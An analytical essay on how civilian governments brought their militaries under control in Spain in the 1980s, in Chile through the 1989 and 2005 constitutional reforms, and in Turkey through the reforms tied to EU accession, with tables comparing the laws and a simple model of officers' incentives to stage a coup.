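Serra built on the work of his predecessor, Alberto Oliart. After the coup, Oliart put civilians into two of the ministry's top posts, including the one that managed the budget. In 1980 the joint chiefs had failed to agree on how to divide some of the money among the services, and the general then in charge of the ministry's finances was too junior to settle the dispute. Oliart also asked a professor of constitutional law and two officers whether the constitution gave the armed forces any autonomy. They concluded that it didn't, and that the king could not exercise his command without the government's countersignature. After his party lost the election, Oliart passed the findings to Serra.

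Gutiérrez Mellado had also helped. In November 1977 he learned that a draft of the constitution named the joint chiefs as the highest military command. He warned Suárez against it, and the clause was dropped. Without his warning, Serra might have had to amend the constitution to remove the chiefs from command. Instead, the Socialists' majority in the lower house, 202 of 350 seats, was enough.

He waited nearly a year before using it. According to the Congreso de los Diputados' *Ley Orgánica 1/1984, de 5 de enero* (1984), the cabinet approved the bill on 26 October 1983 and sent it to parliament under the urgent procedure. Neither house made any important amendment, and the king signed it on 5 January 1984, ten weeks after the cabinet approved it. So the patience Serra describes was mostly in the preparation, and he removed the chiefs' main prerogative quickly once he was ready.

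The main changes, from the text in BOE (1984), were these:

| Office | Organic Law 6/1980 | Organic Law 1/1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime minister | Directs the government's action on defence | Orders, coordinates and directs the armed forces |
| Defence minister | Coordinates defence policy and carries out military policy | Draws up military policy and uses the prime minister's authority over the forces by delegation |
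| Joint chiefs of staff | Highest body in the military chain of command | Advise the prime minister and the minister |
| Chief of the defence staff | No such post | One officer under the minister, whom the cabinet appoints and can dismiss |
| Heads of the three services | Command under the minister's authority | Command under the minister's authority and answer to him directly |

Serra told his Oxford audience that the 1984 changes were meant to make individuals responsible for decisions. Boards had previously shared responsibility for defence, which made it hard to tell who had disobeyed. After the changes, a named minister gave instructions to a named officer. The new chief of the defence staff was responsible for planning joint action by the three services, and the government could put him in command of operations in wartime.

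The rules on appointments were at least as important. Before naming a head of the army, the cabinet had to consult the chief of the defence staff and the army's senior generals, but it didn't have to follow their advice. Nor did it have to pick one of the most senior generals, because it could choose from two ranks, and a general from the lower one would be promoted automatically on appointment. In 1985 another law made the services' councils of senior generals advisory. Until then, according to Puell, a colonel had needed their approval to become a general. This went considerably further than Portugal had in 1982.

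Serra used the new powers at once. In January 1984 the government replaced the whole military leadership and named Admiral Ángel Liberal Lucini as the first chief of the defence staff. A decree that month split the ministry into three parts, one for military operations, one for money and equipment, and one for personnel, and ended the rule that officers had to hold the senior posts. The government changed the military leadership again in 1986 and 1989 while Serra stayed in his post, and he thought this contrast helped convince officers that the government was stable.

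Officers resisted at a lower level. The decree gave the ministry's new departments authority over the corresponding offices in the three services' headquarters, so that the services would follow one policy on matters such as personnel. According to Puell, officers at the headquarters were so reluctant to comply that the government had to repeat the rule in 1987, and in 1989 it listed the offices one by one. This is perhaps the best evidence for Serra's model, because Spain had a clear law by 1984 and still needed five years and a persistent minister to apply it.

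The evidence for agreement among the parties is thinner. Serra claimed in 1986 that all the parties in parliament could broadly accept his reforms, and the easy passage of the 1984 law fits that. But the Socialists could have passed the law alone, and according to Puell the other parties were reluctant to join a common defence policy when González proposed one later in 1984. Still, the opposition seems not to have looked for allies in the military. That is less than a consensus, but it may be all the model requires.

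### Pay, posts and the word "modernisation"

In June 1984 the government raised military pay by between 15.5% for sergeants and 33.2% for lieutenant generals and admirals. It argued that officers earned less than civil servants with similar responsibilities, especially in the higher ranks. The raise increased pay in the top ranks from about 2.2 times a sergeant's pay to 2.57 times.

The cuts followed in December, when a law reduced the army's officers and non-commissioned officers by about 15%. The navy and the air force lost 8% under another law in February 1986. The plan was to cut the total from 66,505 people to 58,223, or by one in eight. Navajas Zubeldia describes this as the carrot and then the stick. Serra later said he had persuaded the cabinet to accept the plan by arguing that a government about to make serious cuts to the forces should pay the remaining officers properly.

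The government created a transitional reserve that surplus officers could enter voluntarily, so nobody had to leave at once. Officers who entered it stopped working but kept their active-service pay and could still be promoted. Each one still cost the ministry about as much as before, so the early savings must have been small. But these officers left without a career grievance like the one that had started the revolt in Portugal.

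The pay rise increased *S*, what a reform leaves to officers, for those who stayed, and the transitional reserve kept it from falling much for those who left. It is less clear whether the money went where it was most needed, because the largest increases went to generals, while a lieutenant colonel had led the assault on parliament.

Serra told his Oxford audience that budget limits had made the cuts necessary, since personnel costs took up 52% of defence spending when he arrived and he wanted to bring them down to 40%. Navajas Zubeldia replies that the limits were not so rigid. On his figures, military spending changed direction only in 1986. *Los presupuestos de defensa en España*, an analysis from the period, similarly describes the 1986 budget as the first since 1977 to grow more slowly than prices, although the 1987 budget rose again. If so, the government did not start restraining military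 spending until after it had taken over the chain of command.

The payments also raise a problem for Serra's rule against negotiation. Bruneau describes the earlier years as an exchange in which officers accepted democracy in return for a promise of new equipment and guarantees about national unity, the monarchy and respect for the law. In January 1977 the cabinet agreed to raise defence budgets by 31% a year. Serra could answer that his rule is meant for the later, consolidating stage, and that a minister who decides on a pay rise alone has not negotiated it. But generals who received a third more pay six months before the government cut their staff would surely have seen the connection, whether or not anybody mentioned it.

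The government also chose its vocabulary carefully. The sociologist Julio Busquets, whom Navajas Zubeldia quotes, explained that ministers talked about "modernisation" rather than "military reform" to avoid irritating officers. "Reform" would have suggested that something was wrong with the army, and it might have recalled the reforms of Manuel Azaña, war minister from 1931 to 1933, whose example the Socialist ministers were anxious to avoid. "Modernisation" was a euphemism, but officers knew that their equipment and training were out of date, and many wanted a modern army even if they had no interest in obeying a civilian.

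Serra didn't always follow the rule. The published text of his Oxford lecture has sections headed "reform" of the defence law and of military justice. He was speaking to an academic audience in January 1986, two years after the most sensitive law passed.

### Courts and careers

Under Franco, the generals in charge of the military regions were also judicial authorities. They convened the courts martial, and the investigating judges and prosecutors depended on them. A 1945 code let these courts try civilians for many offences against the military. A first reform in 1980 allowed appeals against their verdicts to the Supreme Court, which later sentenced the leaders of the 1981 coup to 30 years in prison.

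Two laws of late 1985 went much further. The new military penal code covered only military offences and ended the military courts' power, dating from 1906, to try civilians for offences against the armed forces. The crime of rebellion moved to the ordinary penal code, so future plotters would face civilian judges. Officers could no longer hope for a sympathetic military court, which presumably raised *C*, what plotters stood to lose if a coup failed. The other law left discipline to commanders but let soldiers challenge their punishments in court.

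Serra later said that civilians in 1980 had wanted to keep military courts out of civilian life, whereas from 1983 his ministry wanted to stop military justice from being a separate centre of power. Laws on the organisation and procedure of the military courts completed the reform by 1989.

The government left career reform until last. Law 17/1989, passed that July, set common rules for the whole professional career and tied military education to the general education system. Busquets attributed the delay to the government's gradual and prudent approach. The delay fits a little awkwardly with a model in which law, careers and doctrine have to change together, since Spain changed its chain of command five years before it rewrote the rules on careers. But pay rises, staff cuts and some partial changes at the academies came in the meantime, so perhaps the model requires only that none of the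 three fall too far behind.

Control of conflict depended less on legislation. The Basque separatist group ETA was murdering officers to provoke the army into intervening in politics. Before Serra took office, it killed General Lago, who had opposed the 1981 coup. On 8 December 1982 González and Serra visited the armoured division near Madrid to show respect for the officers killed. When ETA then killed an army captain, some officers wanted to join the fight against it, but the government refused. Serra's reason was that using the army would have supported ETA's claim to be at war with the Spanish state. Navajas Zubeldia adds that the work would have made officers even more political, a reason he thinks Serra forgot.

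### What Navajas adds

Navajas Zubeldia agrees with the main claim and regards most of Spain's "military problem" as solved by 1989. He disagrees with Busquets and others about when this happened. Busquets thought the 1984 law ended the transition in formal, legal terms, but Navajas Zubeldia places the real end several years later. The 1984 law lasted until BOE's *Llei orgànica 5/2005, de 17 de novembre, de la defensa nacional* (2005) replaced it. The preamble to the 2005 law says the basic organisation had hardly changed in the meantime, although it dates that organisation from 1980 and treats the 1984 law as a partial amendment.

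Other parts of the reform took longer than Serra's account suggests. In 1993 the defence ministry admitted that it was still reforming officers' advanced training, and that reform was unfinished when the Socialists left office in 1996. Serra said in Oxford in 1986 that the army, whose old deployment across Spain's cities had served to control the population, was already moving its large units to bases outside them. But the plan that Navajas Zubeldia credits with turning an army of occupation into one for external defence began only in 1994.

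Navajas Zubeldia also doubts Serra's explanation of a failure. Serra said the government hadn't seen how strongly young people rejected compulsory military service, even as the number of conscientious objectors climbed. Navajas Zubeldia thinks ministers knew perfectly well and ignored it.

His most serious reservation concerns the Civil Guard, the force that Tejero led into parliament. In peacetime, the 1980 law made the defence minister responsible for its military tasks and the interior minister responsible for its public order work. In wartime or a state of siege, it answered to the defence minister alone. The 1989 personnel law, which was supposed to complete the reform, reaffirmed that its members were soldiers. Navajas Zubeldia considers this probably unconstitutional. Serra had put the force under ministers' control along with the rest of the military, but soldiers still policed much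 of Spain.

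## Chile: the view that civilians had to bargain under rules the military had written

In Spain, one party's majority in the lower house was enough to put the generals under a minister. Chile's elected governments never had that option, because the constitution of 1980 let a minority in Congress block almost any change to the military's position. A centre-left coalition, the Concertación, held the presidency from 1990 to 2010. On the bargaining view, it got its reforms only when its opponents on the right expected to lose little by them, or even to gain.

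In Chile a reform had to be acceptable to officers and also win the votes of right-wing politicians, many of whom had supported the dictatorship. The acquiescence condition doesn't cover those votes by itself, because it concerns only what officers will accept.

### How the protections fitted together

In November 1977 Pinochet ordered the commission drafting the constitution to create a "security power", through which the armed forces would help to guarantee the basic principles of the state. *Reforma constitucional en Chile* (Cumplido Cereceda, 2006) quotes the order. As leader of the opposition's legal experts in 1989 and then as justice minister, Cumplido spent years trying to undo the security power.

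The military held this power mainly through the National Security Council. Originally, the heads of the army, navy, air force and national police outnumbered the three civilian members, who were the president and the heads of the Senate and the Supreme Court. Any two members could call a meeting. The Council could formally object to any authority's act that it considered a grave threat to national security or the institutional order. Montes and Vial point out that in Chilean administrative law the verb in the text, *representar*, means to deny an act legal effect. This power would have been close to a veto, but the Council never used it.

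The Council also chose some of the people who could protect it. It named two of the seven judges on the Constitutional Court and four of the nine appointed senators, and those four were former commanders. The Supreme Court named three more senators and the president two, but Pinochet was still president when the first nine were chosen. Later presidents needed the Council's consent to dismiss a commander. To change the Council, they needed the approval of the Senate, where appointed senators had the same voting power as elected ones. Ríos Álvarez (2006) adds in *La reforma de 2005 a la Constitución chilena* that the unelected senators needed only a few elected allies to block an amendment.

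The first Senate, in 1990, had 38 elected and nine appointed members. According to *A Matter of the Few* (Fuentes, 2011), the Concertación held 46.8% of the seats, which comes to 22 of the 47. The table compares those 22 votes with the number each kind of law required if every senator voted.

| Kind of vote | Share required | Votes needed with appointed senators (47 seats) | Votes needed without them (38 seats) |
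|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law | Majority | 24 (two short) | 20 (enough) |
| Organic law, such as the one on the armed forces | Four-sevenths | 27 (five short) | 22 (exactly enough) |
| Most constitutional amendments | Three-fifths | 29 (seven short) | 23 (one short) |
| Amendments to the most protected chapters, including the one on the armed forces | Two-thirds | 32 (ten short) | 26 (four short) |

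An organic law is a statute that fills in part of the constitution and needs a special majority. Fuentes gives the Concertación 60% of the seats in the lower house, enough to pass organic laws and most constitutional amendments, so the Senate was the obstacle. Without the appointed senators, the Concertación could have rewritten the rules on military promotions and pensions on its own. It would also have needed only one defector from the right to abolish the appointed seats, instead of the seven it needed with the appointed senators voting.

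Even without them, the elected right could still have blocked changes to the chapter on the armed forces. The electoral system helped keep the right large enough to do so. Each district elected two members, and a list won both seats only if it got more than twice the votes of the next list. A coalition with slightly over a third of the vote could therefore take half the seats.

### The bargain of 1989

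In October 1988 voters rejected eight more years of Pinochet by 55% to 43%. An election was due in December 1989, and the opposition would probably win it. Ríos Álvarez argues that the 1988 defeat made reform possible, because the next president would inherit powers that the regime had designed for Pinochet, including an eight-year term and the right to dissolve the lower house.

Talks began between the Concertación and National Renovation, the more moderate of the two main right-wing parties. Ten constitutional lawyers met for two months. In April 1989 they proposed abolishing most of the unelected seats and giving civilians a majority on the Security Council. The government replied with 19 changes of its own, which left the Senate as it was. The Concertación rejected them, and the government broke off the talks.

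On 10 May, National Renovation proposed the compromise that ended the impasse, which was to keep the appointed senators but add more elected ones. The final agreement raised the number of elected seats from 26 to 38, which cut the appointed share from 25.7% to 19.1%. It also added the comptroller general, who audits the state, to the Security Council, giving civilians as many seats as the commanders. The Council could now only state its concerns, and only to the president, Congress or the Constitutional Court. Amendments to the most protected chapters no longer needed the approval of two successive Congresses.

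The military also gained from the agreement, which moved rules on officers' careers, pensions and budgets into organic law, where a simple majority could not change them. It raised the threshold for amending some chapters of the constitution from three-fifths to two-thirds. The 1978 amnesty and the armed forces' copper income survived. On 30 July 1989, 85.7% of voters approved the package.

Heiss and Navia (2007), in *You Win Some, You Lose Some*, describe the result as a trade in which the military gave up some of its guardianship over democracy for greater autonomy. They add that the opposition could accept or reject the dictatorship's proposals but not modify them. This is true of the final text, which the junta controlled, but seems a little too strong for the weeks before, when the Concertación's refusal and National Renovation's compromise changed the offer.

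The opposition accepted so little after winning a plebiscite partly because the two-Congress rule would have been much harder to remove later, and partly out of fear. Pinochet would remain head of the army and had threatened to end the transition if anyone touched his men. Montes and Vial think he probably couldn't have carried out the threat, but nobody could be sure at the time. Uggla (2005), in *For a Few Senators More?*, similarly concludes that the existing constitution did much to shape the outcome, but that it also depended on how each side judged the other's power.

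Montes and Vial also offer a less flattering reason. The Concertación wanted to keep investors confident and inflation low, and it could not do that while meeting every demand for higher wages, welfare and trials of officers. It could blame the Senate, which its opponents controlled, for the demands it did not meet. If Montes and Vial are right, the Concertación sometimes benefited from the unelected senators it campaigned against.

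### The failed attempts of the 1990s

Patricio Aylwin, who became president in March 1990, had argued since 1984 that the opposition should accept the constitution as a fact and avoid the question of its legitimacy. He kept to this approach as president. When his education minister, Ricardo Lagos, suggested announcing that the president would recover the power to remove senior officers, Aylwin answered that it was not a good moment to do something so strong. He wanted the right's votes for a tax reform, and he settled his disputes with the army informally.

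In December 1990 and again in May 1993, the army put troops on alert while officials were investigating payments it had made to Pinochet's son. Both alerts showed that Pinochet was willing to use the army to pressure the government, though neither was a coup attempt. Claudia Heiss, in Universidad Diego Portales' *Anuario de Derecho Público 2024* (2025), recalls a clash between a president and the head of the national police, Rodolfo Stange, over evidence about human rights violations. The president could not simply dismiss Stange.

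Eduardo Frei, who followed Aylwin in 1994, tried a direct approach. After what Fuentes calls a military uprising in 1995 (a strong term, since the army did not try to seize power), Frei sent Congress a package that would have abolished the appointed senators, weakened the Security Council and restored the power to dismiss officers. He withdrew it some months later because there was no agreement. Montes and Vial count at least four such attempts under Aylwin and Frei. All failed for lack of votes on the right, particularly from the Independent Democratic Union, the party closer to Pinochet.

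The right did agree to other reforms in these years, but in two cases it gave up a rule from the dictatorship once its opponents had begun to benefit from it, which is good evidence for the bargaining view. Under the 1980 rules the president appointed the country's mayors. That suited the right while Pinochet was president, but now it would have let the Concertación fill more than 300 posts that were very useful at election time. In 1991 the right voted for elected municipal councils. In 1997 it supported a Supreme Court reform that required two-thirds of the Senate to approve the president's nominees, which gave the right a veto.

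Fuentes counted every proposal to amend the constitution between March 1990 and March 2010. There were 342, and 24 passed. Presidents introduced 40 and succeeded with 17, or 43%. Members of Congress introduced 302 and succeeded with seven, or about 2%. Fuentes concludes that presidents drove reform because they controlled much of the legislative agenda and had the lawyers to draft compromises. Presidents may also have avoided introducing bills they expected to lose, though not always, as Frei's package shows. Avoiding such bills would make presidents look more effective than they were.

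### Why the appointed seats stopped favouring the right

The system of appointed senators rested on the assumption that the people choosing them would stay friendly to the old regime. After a decade of Concertación presidents, this was much less true. The president chose two of the nine directly and influenced the choice of the others, because more and more of the judges and commanders involved owed their promotions to Concertación governments. Groups of appointed senators had taken their seats in 1990 and 1998, and the next group was due in 2006.

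Lifetime Senate seats were also beginning to favor the center-left. A president who had served six years could sit in the Senate for life. Frei already did, and Lagos, who won the presidency in 2000, would qualify when he left office in March 2006. The right's lifetime senator was Pinochet, who took his seat in 1998 after leaving the army. His arrest in London that October, at the request of a Spanish judge, kept him out of Chile until March 2000 and effectively ended his Senate career.

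By Fuentes's figures, the Concertación held 44.7% of the Senate in 1994 and 50% from 1998. Its candidate was the favourite for the December 2005 presidential election, and another six-year term would have meant 22 years of Concertación presidents in a row. Montes and Vial, writing a few months before the final vote, concluded that the constitution would soon hurt the right more than it helped.

By contrast, a fully elected Senate had become fairly safe for the right. In 1990, abolishing the appointed seats would have given the Concertación the 22 votes it needed to change organic laws. In the Senate that took office in 2006, the first without appointed seats, the Concertación had 20 of the 38 seats and the right had 17, enough to block both organic laws and constitutional amendments. The right could not have known the exact result when it made the deal, but the two-seat districts made something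 like it very likely. The majority it gave up was one it was about to lose anyway, and it could expect to keep its veto for years.

Electoral politics pushed in the same direction. Joaquín Lavín, the right's candidate in the 1999 presidential election, kept his distance from the military regime and nearly won. He got 47.5% to Lagos's 48.0% in the first round and lost the second by 2.6 points. According to Fuentes, Pinochet's arrest had increased public support for human rights and damaged the military's prestige, so a party that needed a few more points to win had good reason to keep its distance too. Loyalty to Pinochet became a greater political liability after an official commission reported on torture under his rule and investigators in the United States found that he had more than $13 million at Riggs Bank in Washington.

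However, seat counts don't explain the whole reform. In July 2000 senators from the right and from the Concertación introduced separate bills. Both abolished the appointed seats, but the right's bill contained nothing on the military's powers. The right was apparently ready to drop the unelected senators four years before it agreed to let the president dismiss commanders. The change in public opinion explains the later concession better than seat counts do. The right also got things it wanted in return, such as more power for Congress to investigate the government.

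### From the Senate agreement to Law 20.050

The two bills went to the Senate's constitutional committee, which spent years merging them. Interior minister José Miguel Insulza attended most of its sessions and tried to keep the discussion narrow. When some senators from his own coalition wanted to add matters such as referendums and freedom of expression, he told them these should wait until the idea of a "protected democracy" was out of the constitution. By June 2001 members and the government had proposed 344 amendments to the draft. The appointed senators proposed 115 of them, more than any other group, and got four accepted.

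The breakthrough came in October 2004 with a three-page agreement. The Senate's president and vice-president, the interior minister and one member of Congress from each party signed it, according to MercoPress' *"Historic" agreement for reforming Chilean constitution* (2004). They agreed to abolish the appointed and lifetime seats and to restore the president's power over the commanders, but left open whether a presidential term should last four years or six.

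To get this, the Concertación conceded on the electoral system. It wanted proportional representation, which the right refused to discuss. The compromise took the two-seat system out of the constitution and put it into an organic law, but a transitional clause kept the three-fifths requirement for changing the way Chile elected senators. Lagos later called this "the typical Chilean way". Congress did not replace the system until 2015.

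The Senate passed the reform in November 2004, and the lower house passed a version with 27 differences the following year. The constitution had no procedure for settling such differences. An informal group from both houses discussed compromise wording, which the government then introduced through presidential vetoes. In August 2005 the full Congress ratified the reform by 150 votes to three, with one abstention. It became Law 20.050 and was published in the official gazette on 26 August.

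These were the main changes to the military's powers, from the accounts by Cumplido Cereceda, Heiss and Ríos Álvarez:

| Power | Before the 2005 reform | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissing a commander | President needed a majority of the Security Council | President decides alone, by a decree giving reasons, after informing both houses |
| Calling the Security Council | President or any two members | President only |
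| Role of the Security Council | Could raise concerns with the president, Congress or the Constitutional Court | Advises the president |
| Members of the Security Council | Four commanders and four civilians | Four commanders and five civilians |
| Senate | 38 elected members, nine appointed, and former presidents for life | 38 elected members, from March 2006 |
| Constitutional Court | Security Council named two of seven judges | Security Council names none of ten |
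| Guaranteeing the institutional order | Armed forces and national police | All state bodies |
| Military courts in wartime | Outside the Supreme Court's control | Under the Supreme Court's supervision |

The president still had to choose each commander from the five most senior officers, and the commander then served a single four-year term. Spanish governments had gained a wider choice in 1984. Chilean presidents now served four years instead of six. In September Lagos signed a consolidated text of the constitution, and his signature replaced Pinochet's.

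Fuentes identifies 27 key players in the 2005 reform, including ministers and their advisers, members of Congress and four academic experts. None was a serving officer. Civilians negotiated with one another over what the military would keep, unlike in Portugal, where the officers who stood to lose power had debated the change in their own Council. But Fuentes built his list from legislative records and 15 interviews with participants, so it could easily miss an officer who made his views known informally.

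He also notes that Chile lacked many of the usual causes of constitutional change. It had no economic or political crisis, no mass movement for reform and no large shift of seats in Congress. This is the best argument for the bargaining view, because it leaves the parties' changing expectations as one of the few possible explanations for the timing. The main alternative is that the military had already changed and the reform only put that change into law. Jorge Tapia makes this case in the symposium *Reformas del año 2005 a la Constitución de la República de Chile* (2006), where seven jurists assess the reform. He calls the reform cosmetic and says that the armed forces had submitted to civilian authority in practice years earlier, especially under Lagos.

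Tapia is probably right that the habit of obedience came before the law. Montes and Vial report that General Izurieta, who took over the army from Pinochet, began to take it out of politics, and that younger officers depended on the government for promotions, pay and equipment. *S* in the acquiescence condition therefore depended on good relations with elected politicians, and officers had less reason to fight for the old protections. But the legal change was more than "cosmetic", because before 2005 a president could not remove a hostile commander alone, however good relations were.

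The two explanations also account for different things. The right's calculations explain how the reform got through Congress, but not why officers let it happen, since a Senate vote can't stop a coup.

### What the reform left undone

Chile's civilian governments had to wait fifteen years for the power to dismiss a general. Montes and Vial nevertheless argue that the country had been stable since at least 1994, with regular elections and strong growth, and that scholars had overstated how much the old rules would damage democracy. They have a point about stability, but governments had kept it partly by not challenging the army.

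The public had very little part in these reforms. No more than about 30 people worked on the 1989 reform, although voters got to approve it, which they did not in 2005. Fuentes went through the press for 2000 to 2005 and found little coverage of the reform beyond opinion pieces. According to Montes and Vial, the participants believed that a wider or more open discussion would endanger the agreement. They may have been correct, since right-wing politicians were abandoning positions that many of their supporters still held.

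Still, the deal did not settle the constitutional question. Politicians introduced 11 amendment bills a year under Lagos and 36 a year under his successor, Michelle Bachelet. Navia, in *If You Can Fix It, Why Replace it?*, counts 43 successful reforms since the return of democracy and argues that the constitution was not too rigid to repair. Heiss thinks secrecy and the remaining supermajority rules stopped Chileans from seeing the 2005 text as a new constitution, although Lagos had presented it as common ground. Voters later backed writing a new constitution by a wide margin, then rejected both drafts. Heiss warns against reading those rejections as support for the existing text.

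Heiss's most interesting criticism is that, after the 2005 reform, the Constitutional Court could block reforms and preserve the order that the 1980 constitution had imposed. The reform gave it the Supreme Court's power to set aside a law in a particular case, and allowed it to strike such laws down altogether. The Court already had to review every organic law before the law took effect. Congress could not impeach its judges, though it could impeach those of the Supreme Court. In one of Heiss's examples, the Court struck down parts of a law to strengthen the consumer protection agency. Critics began to call the Court a "third chamber", and Heiss argues that people came to see its new strength as the counterpart of the military's weakness.

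Others had noticed the danger at once. Cumplido Cereceda, who welcomed the reform, wrote in 2006 that the Court had become a "superpower". In the 2006 symposium, Rodrigo Correa pointed out that the seven sitting judges, including those the Security Council had named, kept their posts. He also criticised Congress for choosing new judges who had publicly supported the original constitution.

The Court nevertheless limited elected governments in a different way from the commanders. The president and Congress choose seven of its ten judges, and its authority does not rest on the threat of a coup, so it is not a reserved domain by Valenzuela's definition. Heiss's argument is better read as being about who benefits from supermajorities. The right lost its military allies but kept a good chance of stopping laws it disliked, which may be one reason it accepted that loss.

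The reform also did little to give civilians the knowledge to run defence. In a December 2025 article, Kenkel and Jenne compare Chile with Brazil by looking at who wrote each country's defence policy papers and whose ideas the papers contain. Their harshest finding is that civilians in Brazil often don't carry out the oversight the law assigns to them. Three of the 28 members of the group that drafted Brazil's first national defence policy in 1995 were civilians.

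Chile does much better in Kenkel and Jenne's comparison. Academics attended the seminars that preceded its defence papers, and civilians in the ministry increasingly set the guidelines. They date the clearest progress from the 2005 reform, which gave the president legal authority over the commanders, and from a 2010 law that reorganised the defence ministry. Serra would have started with the ministry.

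Chile's defence ministry still employs many serving and retired officers, and the country has too few civilian defence experts to replace them. The ministry also lacks the staff to supervise the services properly, so each service keeps considerable freedom over what it teaches its officers. Policy papers are an imperfect measure of civilian control, because a general can accept a civilian's wording and carry on as before. The staff shortage is harder to dismiss, because a minister who can't check what the services are doing has to rely on what they report.

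Kenkel and Jenne do find some deference in Chile, mostly over domestic missions. Governments have sent soldiers to deal with earthquakes, wildfires, social unrest and a conflict with indigenous Mapuche groups in the south. Since 2019, new laws have also allowed the armed forces to help with border control, organised crime and the protection of infrastructure. Officers did not demand this work and took it on with some hesitation. Civilian leaders gave it to them because soldiers were available, and did not build up civilian services to do it.

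## Turkey: the view that the prospect of joining the European Union opened the way

The European Union decided much of what Turkey's armed forces would have to give up, whereas Chileans had settled this among themselves. The EU accepted Turkey as a candidate for membership in December 1999 and then published a report each year on what still had to change. Largely to meet the EU's conditions, parliament amended the constitution in 2001 and 2004 and passed eight packages of laws between February 2002 and July 2004. Several of these changes reduced the generals' political power. According to the outside-conditions view, officers put up with them because most wanted Turkey to join the EU, and they couldn't openly fight the reforms without also fighting membership.

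### A council whose advice governments followed

The main target was the National Security Council, where the president, the prime minister and senior ministers met the top five commanders every month. Each side had five seats, and ministers had to give priority to the Council's recommendations. Eldem (2017) explains in *Democratic Control and Military Effectiveness of the Turkish Armed Forces* that a 1983 law added a permanent secretariat under a general or admiral, which could check whether ministries had carried out the Council's decisions. The law also defined national security to include the state's political, social, cultural and economic interests, so the Council could advise on almost anything. Soler i Lecha, Miralles and colleagues (2006) write in *Drawing Lessons from Turkey's and Spain's Security Sector Reforms for the Mediterranean* that in practice the cabinet always did what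 the Council recommended. In February 1997 the generals used a Council meeting to demand 18 measures against "reactionary" Islam, and by June they and their civilian allies had forced out the Islamist prime minister, Necmettin Erbakan.

### Why officers found it hard to refuse

EU leaders meeting in Helsinki in December 1999 called Turkey "a candidate State destined to join the Union", as quoted in the European Commission's *Regular report from the Commission on Turkey's progress towards accession 2004* (2004). Before membership talks could start, Turkey had to meet the political criteria that the EU had adopted in Copenhagen in 1993, which covered democracy, the rule of law, human rights and minorities. These criteria don't mention armies. More detailed guidance came in an Accession Partnership, which listed Turkey's priorities for reform, and in the Commission's yearly reports on its progress.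 In December 2002 EU leaders agreed to open talks "without delay" if they decided in December 2004 that Turkey met the criteria (European Commission, 2004).

The EU's leverage came mainly from the prospect of membership, not from aid. The Council of the European Union's *Council decision of 19 May 2003* (2003) made aid conditional on progress towards the criteria, but the national programme for 2004 was worth only €235.6 million, while Turkey's defence budget that year was $5.6 billion.

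Officers had several reasons to want EU membership, and *The Turkish Military's March Toward Europe* (Aydinli, Özcan and Akyaz, 2006) makes the fullest case that these reasons explain their cooperation. The generals had supported Westernisation for nearly a century and saw EU entry as its final stage. By 1999 they were also weary of fighting the PKK, the Kurdish separatist group. The EU wanted politicians to take the main responsibility for the Kurdish question, so commanders could go along with Kurdish rights without officially endorsing them or seeming to betray the soldiers who had died. This is a little like Portugal, where some officers were glad to be rid of a political task. Shortly after Helsinki the chief of the general staff, Hüseyin Kıvrıkoğlu, said of the EU's decision, "We support it wholeheartedly." The Council's press releases began to call membership official state policy.

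In June 2003, weeks before parliament cut its powers, the National Security Council declared that Turkey was determined to fulfil its obligations and urged the EU to open talks, the news site SpaceWar reported. Such statements were hard to take back, because a general who then attacked the reforms as a danger to the state had to explain why his own commanders had endorsed the accession process. Eldem argues that the government used EU accession as a shield against the military in much this way.

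In the acquiescence condition, losing the prospect of EU membership would lower *V* as well as raise *C*, because officers whose coup succeeded would be running a country that could no longer expect to join. With the numbers used earlier (*V* = 100, *C* = 80 and even odds), a coup was worth 10 to the officers. If they value the prospect of membership at 30 and expect any coup attempt to end it, a coup is worth 70/2 − 110/2 = −20. The threshold for an acceptable reform falls by the full 30, whatever the coup's odds of success. If membership remained possible after a failed coup, only *V* would fall, and at even odds the threshold would drop by 15.

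This argument depends on officers believing that the EU would keep its word. Mike Emerson, an analyst in Brussels, told RFE/RL (2003) that a credible conditional offer would greatly help Turkey carry out its reforms. Many officers had doubts. According to Soler i Lecha and colleagues, the armed forces feared that the EU had ulterior motives for weakening Turkey, and the general staff became more conservative about the membership criteria after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Officers could also support membership in principle while hoping that the EU would make an exception for their army.

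### The changes of 1999 to 2002

The earliest reform came before Turkey became a candidate. Its state security courts tried cases such as terrorism and organised crime, and one of the three judges on each panel was a military officer. Parliament removed the military judges in June 1999, during the trial of the PKK's leader, Abdullah Öcalan, and six months before the Helsinki meeting. The pressure had come partly from the European Court of Human Rights, which belongs to the Council of Europe rather than the EU. In 1998 it had ruled that a civilian tried by such a panel could reasonably doubt the panel's independence. The courts continued without military judges until May 2004, when a constitutional amendment abolished them and most of their cases went to new regional criminal courts.

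The constitutional amendment of October 2001 gave civilians a majority on the National Security Council and limited the council to giving advice. According to the European Commission's 2002 report, the number of civilians rose from five to nine, against five officers. By 2005 the number of civilians had fallen to seven. Before the amendment, the officers needed only one civilian vote for a majority, and Aydinli and colleagues write that the president often sided with them.

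The Commission found that the Council did not seem to work any differently after the amendment, though on paper it had lost a great deal. The commanders still had great influence and campaigned publicly on issues such as broadcasting and education in Kurdish. The amendment had not changed the secretariat's powers, and a year later parliament had still not passed the bill to implement it. A new broadcasting law even strengthened the Council's role on the board that supervised radio and television.

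A less prominent reform probably changed daily life more. Officers of the gendarmerie, a militarised police force, lost the right to stand in for absent provincial governors. In May 2002 the Council also recommended phasing out emergency rule in the last Kurdish provinces still under it, and the government had lifted it everywhere by the end of the year. Emergency rule had given soldiers a great deal of power in the region, so the recommendation is some evidence that the commanders were prepared to give some of it up.

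### The law of 2003

The seventh reform package, which parliament passed on 30 July 2003, changed the secretariat. The account below draws on Eldem and the European Commission's 2004 report. Some of the changes took effect only through a regulation of January 2004.

| Matter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary general | A serving general or admiral | Could be a civilian, whom the prime minister proposed |
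| Following up the Council's recommendations | The secretariat, on behalf of the president and prime minister | A deputy prime minister |
| Information | Ministries had to give the secretariat the documents it asked for, including classified ones | No such duty |
| Security investigations | The secretariat could start its own | It could not |
| Special funds | The secretariat managed them | The prime minister controlled them |
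| Meetings | Monthly, and the chief of staff could also call one | Every two months, unless the president or prime minister called one |

The change in who followed up on the Council's advice was perhaps the most important. Before 2003, a ministry that ignored the advice had to answer to a general who had access to its files, but after that it dealt with a politician from its own government. The secretariat's staff later shrank from 408 to 305, according to the European Commission's 2005 report.

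In August 2003 the Washington Institute, an American think tank, judged that the package eliminated the structural means through which the military had influenced politics. This was a fair description of the change to the secretariat, but it overstated the package's overall effect, since the commanders kept their seats on the Council and much else.

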